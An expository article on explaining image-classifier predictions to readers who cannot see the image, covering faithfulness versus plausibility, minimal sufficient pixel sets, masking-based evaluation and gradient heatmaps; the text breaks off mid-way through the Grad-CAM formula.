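# Explaining an image classifier's prediction without showing the image

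## What it means to explain a prediction without showing the image

An image classifier is a trained model that takes an image and outputs one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them over a large set of labelled examples. Because no person chooses the weights, nobody can read the reason for a prediction from them. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reason afterwards, usually by showing the same image with the regions that mattered most to the prediction highlighted.

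An explanation E accounts for the prediction f(x) that a classifier f makes for an image x. Suppose x is a photograph of a brown dog with floppy ears and a red collar, standing on a lawn in front of a wooden fence, and f(x) = "dog". E has to explain why f output "dog", not why the animal is a dog. If f had output "goat", there would be just as much to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on how to evaluate explanations of language models, likewise argue that a method should handle wrong predictions just as it handles right ones. The question here is whether E can explain the prediction to a reader, either a person or another model, who receives E but never sees x.

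### Reasons to withhold the image

Some readers cannot see the image. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) considers blind and low-vision people who ask questions of vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. In other cases the image is private, such as a medical scan, and its owner would release a reason for the prediction but not the image.

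There is also a reason to withhold the image when everyone is allowed to see it. Suppose a researcher shows someone the photograph with the ears highlighted and asks what the classifier predicted. The person answers "dog", but would have said the same with the fence highlighted, or with no highlighting at all. A researcher who credits the highlighting has actually measured the person's ability to recognize a dog. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common test of this kind, forward simulation, in which a person gets the input and the explanation, has no access to the model, and tries to predict the model's decision. When the input is a clear photograph of a dog and the classifier is accurate, the person can usually predict the decision from the photograph alone.

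The same problem arises in ordinary use of the highlighted photograph. A bright patch over the ear shows only a location, and the reader sees that the ear is floppy by looking at the photograph under the patch. Without the photograph, E must also describe what is there.

### Two trivial explanations

One way to explain f(x) = "dog" is to reveal every operation and parameter in the network. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that the network's owner can always give this perfectly complete explanation. Its example is ResNet, a popular design for image classifiers, which has about 5 × 10⁷ learned parameters and performs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a single image. Checking the calculation at one operation per second would take a person more than 300 years and would only confirm that the output is "dog". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,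 says in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022) that the weights are how the network works, and that a large enough table of inputs and outputs would serve as well, but that people want another kind of explanation.

At the opposite extreme, E can be the word "dog". The reader can then name the prediction with certainty but has learned nothing about why f made it. This is the purest form of label leakage, where an explanation reveals the label through something other than evidence.

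Neither the complete explanation nor the repeated label is useful. The complete explanation contains the reason for the prediction, but in a form no person can extract, and it includes the image x, which the problem doesn't allow. The repeated label is easy to read but doesn't explain the prediction.

### Counting the information

The gap between these extremes can be put in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Classifiers commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value:

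224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits.

This is the raw size. A compressed file of the same photograph is many times smaller, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. ResNet's weights, at 32 bits each, take up about 1.6 billion bits, more than a thousand times the raw size of the photograph.

Specifying one of 1,000 equally likely labels takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. For a reader to work out from E alone which of the 1,000 labels f predicted, E must be able to take at least 1,000 different values, so its format needs at least that much room. An explanation that gives evidence will normally need more, because two photographs of dogs can need different evidence even when they have the same label.

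If E answers yes or no for each of 100 concepts, where a concept is a property of an image that people can name, such as "floppy ears", its answers carry at most 100 bits. They reach that bound only if each concept is present in half of all images and the concepts are statistically independent. No real list comes close to meeting these conditions, since concepts such as "muzzle" and "fur" tend to appear together. If each concept is present in one image out of ten, the bound drops to about 47 bits. If E names exactly five of the 100 concepts as present, there are 75,287,520 possible choices, so the bound is about 26 bits.

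The information in a 20-word sentence can only be estimated roughly. If each word were a free choice from a vocabulary of 10,000, the sentence would carry 20 × 13.3, or about 270 bits. That is too high, because English is predictable. A rule of thumb of one bit per character, with six characters per word including the space, gives about 120 bits. The sentence therefore carries perhaps 120 to 270 bits, or 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the bits in the raw photograph, and some of those encode grammar.

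A useful explanation therefore takes between 10 and 1.2 million bits, and one made of words or concepts is very near the bottom of that range. But the number of bits is a poor guide to how useful an explanation is. Four pixels of the photograph take up 96 bits, about as much as all 100 concept answers, yet a reader would learn nothing from them. Words convey more in the same number of bits because the reader already knows what a floppy ear is and which animals have them.

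Adding detail to an explanation helps only up to a point. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports two earlier findings. Kulesza and colleagues varied how completely explanations described a recommender system, and found that completeness was important for people to form an accurate picture of the system. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people had more difficulty simulating a model of house prices when the explanation was longer.

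### True, faithful, sufficient

People who call an explanation "good" may be judging how E compares with the image, how it compares with what happened inside the classifier, or what a recipient makes of E alone. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

**Truth to the image** means that everything E lists as present in the image is there. Suppose E is "there is a wooden fence in the background", which is true, but f did not use the fence, so painting it out leaves the prediction unchanged. Then E mentions nothing that f used, a picture of the fence alone would not make f output "dog", and no reader would guess "dog" from E.

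False explanations are a practical problem because they can be convincing. In an example from He and colleagues, a vision-language model had to name the time of day in a photograph. It answered "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its peak. The right answer was "afternoon". The model had invented the shadows, and its explanation left out the time on the clock, which would have settled the matter. Someone who could see the photograph would have noticed the error. To catch such errors for people who can't see the image, He and colleagues have a language model turn the explanation into yes/no questions about visual details, which another model with access to the image answers. The share of "yes" answers is the explanation's Visual Fidelity score, which was 0.50 for the noon explanation. They describe the score as showing how "faithful" an explanation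 is to the image, meaning how true it is of the image.

E is **faithful**, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, when it correctly reports what f used to reach its prediction. Suppose f computes a score for floppy ears, and a curled brown leaf by the fence raises that score. Let E be "a floppy ear beside the fence". E is false of the image because there is no ear there, but it correctly reports the feature that f detected and used. E is sufficient for neither f nor a reader, because the leaf alone would not make f predict "dog", and a reader told only about a floppy ear could not tell whether the animal was a dog, a rabbit or a goat.

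Plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, is the property most often mistaken for faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right and whether the explanation is faithful. Good arguments for the correct answer do not establish faithfulness either, since they exist independently of how any model arrived at that answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers explanations in vision-language tasks, quotes a warning from Camburu about this confusion. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of the evaluation of faithfulness, since a person who could judge whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

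**Sufficiency for the classifier** means that f gives the same label when it receives only the content that E names or shows. If E is part of a photograph, we can test this by keeping that part, replacing the rest with a filler value, and running f again. If E is a sentence, someone first has to turn the words back into something f can take as input. To test necessity, we remove the content instead and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg list both tests among the ways researchers try to measure faithfulness, with the removal test under the name "comprehensiveness". The tests give evidence about faithfulness, but their results don't always match it. Gilpin and colleagues note that neural networks are easily fooled into misclassifying inputs with no resemblance to the true category. Suppose f labels a photograph "dog", and E is a square of coloured speckle, made from scratch,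 that f also happens to label "dog". E is sufficient for the classifier, even though the speckle is nowhere in the photograph, f never used it to classify the photograph, and a reader sees only noise.

**Sufficiency for the reader** means that a reader who has only E can tell which label f predicted, and why. "Why" here means the reasons E gives; whether f relied on those reasons is a question of faithfulness. Suppose E is "a lead, a chewed ball and a bowl marked REX lie next to the animal". Any reader will say "dog" and can explain why. But E is unfaithful, because none of these objects is in the photograph and f cannot have used them. Given a picture of only the three objects, f would more likely output "ball".

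An explanation can help the reader without being faithful, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. They imagine a system that explains a text classifier's predictions by highlighting parts of the text. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users learn to distrust explanations that highlight punctuation and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the classifier used.

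The most worrying explanation is one that passes every test except faithfulness. Suppose f predicted "dog" mainly because of the lawn, since most dogs in its training images were outdoors, while E is "floppy ears, a long muzzle and a collar". E is true and satisfies the reader, and f might well predict "dog" from a crop of the head too. The reader will then expect f to classify a goat on a lawn correctly, but it may not. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case.

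Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation approximates the model's process, so by definition it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from that process. The bit counts suggest the same, since a sentence of a couple of hundred bits stands in for 10¹⁰ operations. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

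### Description, definition and explanation

When an explanation is a sentence, it is easy to confuse with a description or a definition. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) use seabirds to illustrate the difference in *Generating Visual Explanations*. A description depends only on the image, a definition depends only on the label, and an explanation has to fit both.

Their example uses two photographs of a Laysan albatross, one in flight and one on the water, and a photograph of a western grebe. The definition of the albatross is the same for both of its photographs: a seabird with a hooked yellow beak, black back and white belly. The description of the albatross on the water, "a large bird with a white neck and a black back in the water", is identical to the description of the grebe, so it cannot distinguish the two birds. The explanation changes with the photograph but cites only features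 that mark the species. For the bird in flight, it cites the large wingspan, hooked yellow beak and white belly. For the bird on the water, it cites the hooked yellow beak, white neck and black back.

For the dog on the lawn, "a brown animal standing on grass" would be a description, and a dictionary entry for "dog" would be a definition. The dictionary entry identifies the label for a reader who cannot see the photograph, but it would be the same for a poodle on a sofa, and it may list features that this photograph does not show. Hendricks and colleagues found this with the downy woodpecker. Their model's definition includes a red spot on the head, which is visible in one of their photographs but not in another.

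Hendricks and colleagues tested whether the difference between explanations and descriptions matters to a reader without the image. A text classifier that received only the generated sentence named the right species, out of 200, for 59.13% of explanations and 22.32% of descriptions. This comparison favors the explanations because the same classifier was used to reward the explanation model during training, and the researchers themselves call the metric unfair. The gap was much smaller with people. Workers read a sentence and chose between two photographs, and at least four out of five picked the right one for 56% of explanations and 52% of descriptions. That is a difference of eight images out of 200, which could easily be chance.

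Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection" explanations, which describe how the model arrived at its output (a certain filter had a high activation), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visual evidence fits the output (the bird has red eyes). They chose to produce justifications because these may be more useful to non-experts. Their explanation of the albatross is meant to be true to the image and sufficient for the reader. They do not claim that their explanations are faithful to the model, and they leave open whether the classifier used the beak.

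### Hinton's 2

Hinton doubts that anyone should expect more than this, because people can't explain how they recognise things either. His favourite example is the handwritten digit. When someone explains how they recognise a 2, Hinton will find a 2 that violates the explanation, such as one with a vertical tail. "We don't know how we recognise a two, we can't explain it," he told AIhub. He would gain confidence in a network as he does in a person, by showing it a lot of 2s and seeing whether it gets them right.

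Hinton had made the point in a 2018 video, and the computer scientist Jessica Hullman responded on a statistics blog in *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse your uninterpretable model* (2021). She quotes her co-blogger Keith, who accepts that people cannot say why they see a 2, an idea he traces to Herbert Simon, but denies that anything follows for models. He argues that a prediction model is an abstraction people have built, like a triangle on a plane, and that people can work out what an abstraction implies even when they cannot understand the reality it represents. Hullman is not sure she fully grasps the distinction. She notes that a single node of a neural network is a simple abstraction, but doubts that thinking about nodes helps anyone understand the whole network. She adds that people are not quite as helpless as Hinton suggests, because someone who cannot say why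 they see a 2 may still be able to point to the part of the mind responsible, which is where debugging starts.

In her reply, she defends the wish for explanations more than the available methods. In a later post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), she writes that machine-learning work on explanation has always struck her as more an academic exercise than a real attempt to align people's expectations with what models can do.

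We lose little by accepting Hinton's position for digits. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists postal code sorting among the systems that need no explanation. A track record is less help to someone who has to decide about one prediction. If f is right 95% of the time, that figure is the same for every photograph, so it can't show whether f is wrong about this one. Keith's side of the argument also has a practical advantage that he does not mention. Anyone who has the image can erase the lawn and run the classifier again, as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person's moment of recognition. They can therefore test a claim about what the classifier used instead of accepting it on trust.

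## Showing only the part of the image that settles the prediction

Erasing the lawn and running the classifier again tests one claim about one region. If we keep erasing, and put back anything whose removal changes the label, we end up with a part of the photograph that the classifier still labels "dog" but wouldn't if we erased any more. We can use that part as the explanation E. The reader does see some of the image, but often less than a tenth of it, and has to judge from those pixels alone. E is true to the image because every pixel comes from the photograph. It is harder to establish that E is faithful or that it helps the reader.

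### Searching for a minimal part

*Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation as a minimal subset of the image's pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same label when all other pixels have the background colour. "Minimal" means that no smaller selection of those pixels would be enough, although a smaller set elsewhere in the image may also be enough.

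A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 2^50,176 subsets, so nobody can check them all. Sun and colleagues' tool, DeepCover, borrows a shortcut from software debugging. Programmers hunting for a bug run many tests and rank the statements in the program by how much more often they ran in failed tests than in passed ones. DeepCover ranks pixels in a similar way:

1. Mask a random fifth of the pixels, run the classifier, and record whether the label is still "dog".
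2. If the label survived, mask a further sixth of the image next time; if it changed, mask a sixth less. Repeat until there are 2,000 masked copies, with the two outcomes roughly in balance.
3. Score each pixel by comparing the copies that kept the label with the copies that lost it.
4. Start from a blank image and add pixels in order of score, running the classifier as they go in, until "dog" returns.

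Suppose 1,000 copies kept the label "dog" and 1,000 lost it. A pixel on the muzzle was visible in 700 of the copies that kept the label and 300 of those that lost it, while a pixel on the fence was visible in 500 of each. Tarantula, one of the four scoring formulas that DeepCover uses, compares these rates. If the formula is written so that a high score favours the label, the muzzle pixel scores 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7 and the fence pixel scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the muzzle pixel is added to the explanation first.

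The result may not be strictly minimal, because a pixel added early can become unnecessary once later ones are added. Sun and colleagues expect this redundancy to be small, and cite a finding that people prefer explanations with some redundancy.

The search was tested on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with the classifier VGG16. For nearly 40% of the photographs, VGG16 needed no more than 10% of the pixels to give the same label as it gave the whole image. The next best method, Extremal, achieved this for about half as many photographs.

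A small part of the image may not be the part the classifier used, so Sun and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. They pasted a piece of a red panda into unrelated pictures and collected 1,000 that two classifiers labelled "red panda". The pasted pixels should be the reason for that label. A method succeeded if the overlap between its top-ranked pixels and the pasted piece was at least half of their combined area. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7% of cases and Extremal in 70.7%. When the threshold was raised to 70%, DeepCover's success rate fell to 9.8%, below the 25.7% of another method, RISE. DeepCover therefore usually finds the panda but does not match its outline closely.

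In one example, a classifier correctly labelled a picture "cowboy hat", but DeepCover returned the face under the hat. A reader who can see the whole picture learns that the classifier may be relying on the wrong part of it, but a reader shown only the face would not guess the label.

### LIME's greyed-out patches

Explanations in this form are older than DeepCover. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which first divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of patches and records the classifier's confidence in the label each time. Then it fits a simple additive model g, in which every patch has a weight and the visible patches' weights add up to a predicted confidence. The fit minimises

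Σ π(z) (p(z) − g(z))²,

where z is an altered image, p(z) is the classifier's confidence on it, and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original. LIME shows the patches with large positive weights and leaves the rest grey.

For one picture, the classifier's top three labels were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21), and LIME selected a different part of the picture for each. The guitar was acoustic, but the part selected for "electric guitar" contained the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

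Unlike DeepCover, LIME does not run the classifier on the displayed patches to check that it still gives the same label. LIME's weights come from an additive approximation, which fits badly when two patches matter only in combination. Patches also cannot explain a prediction based on a property of the whole image, such as that of a model Ribeiro and colleagues mention, which labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

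LIME's explanations helped people judge a classifier when they could also see the photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. But the students saw the full photographs both times, and a reader who received only some patches of snow would have little reason to say "wolf".

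### Halpern's definition

DeepCover tests sufficiency against a single blank background. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern published a more general definition of explanation in 2016, building on his earlier work with Judea Pearl about what it means for one event to cause another. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply it to images. Each pixel is a variable, the classifier's output is another, and a "context" amounts to one possible image. An explanation is a statement X = x, meaning that certain pixels have certain values. It explains the output o, relative to a set K of contexts, under these conditions:

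- **Sufficiency:** setting the pixels X to x gives the output o in every context in K.
- **Necessity:** in every context in K where the pixels already have those values and the output is o, at least one pixel of X belongs to an actual cause of o. If pixels do not influence each other, an actual cause is a minimal group of pixels whose values would have to change for the output to change. The group may include pixels outside X.
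- **Minimality:** no smaller part of X meets both conditions.
- **Possibility:** X = x and o occur together in at least one context in K.

The necessity clause can hold even if changing X alone would not change the label. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election in which any one of three votes is enough for a candidate to win. Suppose A and C vote for her. A's vote explains the result, even though she would have won without it, because A is one of the voters who would all have to change their votes for her to lose. Under an earlier adaptation of Halpern's definition, by Mothilal and colleagues, only the three votes together would count as an explanation.

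Like this election, an image can have more than one sufficient explanation. Chockler and Halpern describe a photograph of a cat for which a tool might return the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Each is an acceptable explanation, and most tools return only one. If f would predict "dog" from the head alone and also from the lawn alone, a reader who is shown only the head learns something true about f but doesn't learn that the lawn is also enough. A list of several sufficient parts would be a better guide, though it would show more of the image.

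Requiring the clauses to hold in every context is strict, so Halpern's definition also has a probabilistic version, in which a partial explanation has goodness (α, β). α is a lower bound on the probability that the necessity clause holds among contexts where X = x and the output is o, and β is a lower bound on the probability that setting X to x gives o. If pasting the dog's ears and muzzle into the images in K gives "dog" 90% of the time, β can be as high as 0.9.

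### When there is no telling part

The label "no tumour" on a brain scan is a problem for all of these searches, because no region of the scan shows the absence of a tumour. A blank image may get the same label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) points out that in that case the minimal sufficient set is empty. Ranking pixels doesn't help either, because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so every pixel matters equally.

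Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition can stay as it is. For sufficiency, the pixels in the explanation must make "no tumour" highly probable. For necessity, some of them must belong to a minimal group of pixels that, if changed, would change the label to "tumour".

Because tumours are rare, almost any single pixel can pass as an excellent explanation for "no tumour". If one scan in 200 shows a tumour, fixing that pixel still gives the output "no tumour" about 99.5% of the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore take the probabilities from patients whose doctors already suspect a tumour, and require α and β very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour there.

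They compare this to a radiologist who points to the most suspicious regions and says why they are harmless. Lowering β can imitate this, as can choosing K so that all unsuspicious regions are blank. If doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, a "net" of pixels also works, as long as neighbouring pixels in the net are closer together than that size and none can be part of a tumour.

This definition seems right, but computing such an explanation looks harder than computing one for "tumour", as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. Such an explanation also works poorly when the image must be withheld. A net has to cover the whole brain, so the owner of a private scan would release a coarse copy of it. A reader who receives scattered grey dots must also already know what healthy tissue looks like at each of them.

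### Sufficient, necessary and complete

Kelly and Chockler use a stricter idea of necessity than the election example, the plain removal test: masking the part must change the label by itself. They define several kinds of explanation, each of which must also be minimal:

| Explanation | Label from the part alone | Label from the rest of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Same | Any |
| Necessary | Any | Different |
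| Complete | Same | Different |
| δ-complete | Same, with at least δ times the original confidence | Different |
| 1-complete | Same, with exactly the original confidence | Different |

The confidence condition matters because part of an image can get the right label with very low confidence. The classifier ResNet50 labels a photograph of a washbasin with confidence 0.60, but gives a tiny sufficient part of it the same label with confidence 0.04, which can be enough to rank first among 1,000 possible labels. If δ = 0.5, the part must reach 0.30. The formal definition applies the same minimum to the confidence of whatever label the rest of the image gets, although the published algorithm checks only the part.

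The classifier gives the δ-complete part of the washbasin a confidence of 0.757, higher than the 0.60 it gives the whole photograph. Without that part, it outputs "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler add what they call adjustment pixels only to bring the confidence back down to 0.60. With these pixels, the 1-complete explanation covers 82% of the photograph.

A 1-complete explanation is a part of the image that gets the same label from the classifier as the whole image, with the same confidence to four decimal places in the default setting. The classifier's confidence in the other labels may still differ. The adjustment pixels show what a merely sufficient explanation leaves out. For the washbasin, these pixels lowered the classifier's confidence, so a reader who gets only the supporting part will overestimate that confidence.

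Kelly and Chockler measured the sizes of both kinds of part on three classifiers and three sets of photographs. They ranked the pixels with their own tool, ReX, which estimates each pixel's causal responsibility for the label, and then with LIME and with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method. Sufficient parts, which bring back the label, averaged about 4% of the image with ReX and 14% with LIME. With Grad-CAM they averaged about 5% on ResNet50 but 61% on another classifier, Swin_t. 1-complete parts, which also bring back the confidence, were similar in size under all three rankings, at 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM.

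Even the tiny part of the image that ReX keeps takes far more bits than a sentence. It averages 2,173 pixels, or 52,152 bits at 24 bits per pixel. The choice of which pixels to keep can carry up to about 13,000 more bits. Ten bits are enough to name the label, so the mask's shape alone could easily encode it.

Their results also show that a sufficient part can stop being sufficient when more of the image is restored. ResNet50 labels one photograph "ladybug" with confidence 0.46. A small part of the photograph gets the same label on its own, but adding at most 20 more of its pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which the part must keep the label no matter which of the other pixels are masked. Checking this exactly is intractable, so their algorithm approximates it.

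### Choosing how often the part must work

Searching each image for a minimal part takes many runs of the classifier. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, instead set one cutoff in advance and let the user decide how often the kept region must preserve the prediction. They begin with any method that gives each pixel a score. For each image in a calibration set, they find the highest cutoff at which the kept pixels still get the original label. They then pick a single cutoff low enough for nearly all of those images. With 99 calibration images and a target of 95%, it has to be low enough for at least 94, because the formula counts the new image as one more success. For a new photograph, they keep every pixel scoring at or above the cutoff.

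This method applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to give a guarantee about the next case, provided that case comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. Alkhatib and Lowry prove that, for a target of 95%, the probability of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the label is at most 5%.

One experiment on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, used FastSHAP scores and kept whole superpixels. With a 95% target, it kept 37% of the image on average and preserved the label 96.0% of the time. Lowering the target to 85% reduced the region to 23% of the image and preserved the label 90.1% of the time. Much more of the image has to be kept when the classes are hard to tell apart. For 102 kinds of flower, a 95% target kept 95% of the image, which explains very little about the prediction.

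When the method kept individual pixels instead of superpixels, it often missed its target. When the target was 95%, the label stayed the same for only 84.8% of Imagenette photographs and 87.6% of pet photographs. The ladybug example suggests why. The proof bounds the chance that the cutoff is too high for a new image. If the cutoff is lower than that image needs, the method keeps extra pixels. The guarantee then applies to the label only if extra pixels never change it, but with real classifiers they sometimes do.

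### Scoring a part by masking

We can use the same keeping and removing to grade any explanation that picks out pixels. Suppose f classifies the original photograph as "dog" with confidence 0.90. We cut the photograph into four equal pieces, and some method ranks them from most to least important: head, body, lawn, fence. We insert the pieces into a blank image in that order, and separately delete them from the full photograph in the same order.

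| Pieces inserted or deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after inserting | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Confidence after deleting | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If E is the head alone, its sufficiency score is the confidence lost by keeping only E, which is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 (lower is better). Its comprehensiveness score is the confidence lost by removing E, which is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. A higher comprehensiveness score is better, since a large loss means the rest of the image could not make up for the missing head.

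The two rows of the table are the insertion and deletion curves, which measure the quality of the whole ranking rather than one part of it. With straight lines joining the points, the area under the insertion curve is 0.71 (higher is better) and the area under the deletion curve is 0.28 (lower is better). If the method had ranked the pieces in the opposite order, the two areas would have been swapped.

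Sun and colleagues report a simpler version of the deletion test, which measures the share of pixels they must mask before the label changes. When they masked pixels in the order DeepCover ranked them, masking at most 2% changed the label for 60% of the images. With Extremal's ranking, they had to mask up to 4% to change the label for as many images.

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree even when both are correct. If the head and the lawn are each enough for f to predict "dog", the head has an excellent sufficiency score but a poor comprehensiveness score, because the lawn keeps the confidence high after the head is removed. We can infer from the two scores that something outside the head was also enough for the label.

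### Are masked images a fair test?

All of this depends on running the classifier on images with most of their content removed, and f's training data probably contained nothing like a dog's muzzle on a plain grey background. If the label changes when the muzzle is masked, the cause may be the missing muzzle or the unfamiliar grey. If the label stays the same, f may be responding to the outline of the mask. The objection applies to DeepCover, LIME and every masking score, since they all rely on f's output for altered images and not only for the original photograph.

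One reply is to choose a better filler, and Alkhatib and Lowry describe the options. A fixed value, such as the average colour, is simple, and they use it themselves. Random values from other images are unrelated to the kept pixels, so they can produce unrealistic combinations. Sampling values that fit the kept pixels gives realistic pictures, but it can undermine a removal test. If we delete the dog's head and a good model fills the gap to match the body, it will paint in another dog's head. The confidence stays high, so we can't tell whether f needed the head.

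Another reply is to fill the rest of the image in many different ways and trust only a part that keeps its label every time. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow this, and the filler can be a different image. If the classifier labels the part "dog" on grey, on noise and on a photograph of a kitchen, the label is probably not due to one odd background, though all of these pictures may still be unusual.

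A third approach is to train a classifier on masked images, so that such images are no longer unusual to it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did this with CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. In each image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the classifier's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels, about 51, remained. Classifiers trained on full images labelled these remnants as accurately as the originals, and were on average slightly more confident about them. Carter and colleagues then trained new classifiers on only these remnants, and accuracy hardly fell when they tested them on remnants of unseen images. On ImageNet, they could discard 90% of the pixels with a similar result.

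Carter and colleagues conclude that the few remaining pixels contain real statistical patterns of the data, which cannot be dismissed as an effect of how unusual masked images are. This is good evidence, but a trained classifier chose which pixels to keep in both the training and test images, so the positions of the pixels may pass on its prediction to the new classifier. They found that random selections of 5% were much less predictive, but random selections lack both the informative pixels and the informative choice, so this comparison doesn't separate the two. Retraining also shows what a new classifier can learn from the remaining pixels, not what f used.

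There is also direct evidence that the remnants are specific to one classifier. One ResNet18 network labelled the remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, labelled them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the data offer many different patterns for a classifier to rely on. We would equally expect this result if the search had partly exploited quirks in one network's response to masked images. Either way, a sufficient part explains one particular classifier's prediction and does not summarise what makes the picture a dog.

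### Parts that people cannot read

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to people. To check whether people could make sense of so few pixels, they gave four people 100 CIFAR-10 images that the classifiers had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants saw each image with 5%, then 30%, then 50% of its pixels, and chose among the ten classes each time. Carter and colleagues report that people could not make out meaningful features when 95% of the image was masked. The classifiers needed less than 5% of the image, on average, to reach 99% confidence.

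Such a part is true to the image and sufficient for the classifier, but it is useless to a reader who doesn't have the image. A reader who has the image can at least see from the scattered dots that f does not need the dog's shape. The size of the part can still be informative. Misclassified images often had smaller sufficient sets, so a prediction that rests on very few pixels deserves more suspicion.

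In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (2016), Shimon Ullman and colleagues looked for the minimal parts of photographs that people can recognise. They began with patches that people could name, and cropped or blurred them in small steps until most people could no longer name them. A patch is minimal if people recognise it but fail to recognise every slightly smaller or coarser version. Often, most people could name one patch but very few could name the next, almost identical one. The computer models they tested showed no comparable drop.

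A person's minimal patch and a classifier's minimal set need not coincide. A small square with a dog's eye and nose might be enough for anyone to say "dog" but not enough for f to predict it, and the same person would see only dots in f's 51 pixels. Kelly and Chockler accept this and say they do not mean to imply that causal explanations are easier to interpret than other kinds. We could require larger, connected regions, as LIME does with its superpixels, or add pixels until a person recognises the object. But if f relied on scattered pixels, these additions would make the explanation easier to read by including content that f did not need.

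The alternative is to change the classifier. Carter and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several networks, or randomly dropping input pixels during training, made the sufficient parts more meaningful. They consider both partial remedies, because the patterns are in the training data and a classifier that uses them scores well on the usual tests.

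## Heatmaps when the picture is taken away

DeepCover, ReX and LIME all score the pixels or patches of a photograph before they choose which ones to keep. We can give the reader these scores as a heatmap, a grid with one number for each pixel or region, instead of cutting out the best-scoring part. Researchers usually overlay the grid on the photograph in colour, and often evaluate how it ranks the pixels or regions with insertion and deletion curves. A reader who can't be shown the photograph would get only the grid.

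### Scoring pixels with gradients

Masking methods run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times. Someone with access to the weights can score every pixel with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Let h_c(x) be the classifier's raw score for label c, before it turns the scores into confidences. The heatmap's value at position (a, b) is the gradient

∂h_c(x) / ∂x_{a,b},

which is how fast the score for c changes as that pixel gets brighter. If raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.03, the gradient is 3.

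A gradient measures the effect of a small change in a pixel, which can differ from what the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose the score is min(2x, 1), so it rises with the pixel's value x until x = 0.5 and then stays flat. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, even though turning the pixel from black to white took the score from 0 to 1. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) describes several variants of the method. Integrated gradients solves this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often all black, to the photograph, and multiplying the average by the change in the pixel's value. Here the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying by the pixel's change of 1 gives a contribution of 1, which equals the change in the score. SmoothGrad, another variant,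 averages the gradients of several copies of the photograph, each with random noise added.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works on larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter k in the last convolutional layer produces an activation map A_k, a grid of how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM gives each filter a weight α_k, the average gradient of the label's score over the H × W cells of its map:

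α_k = (1/HW) Σ_{i,j} ∂h_c / ∂A_k(i, j), heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k),

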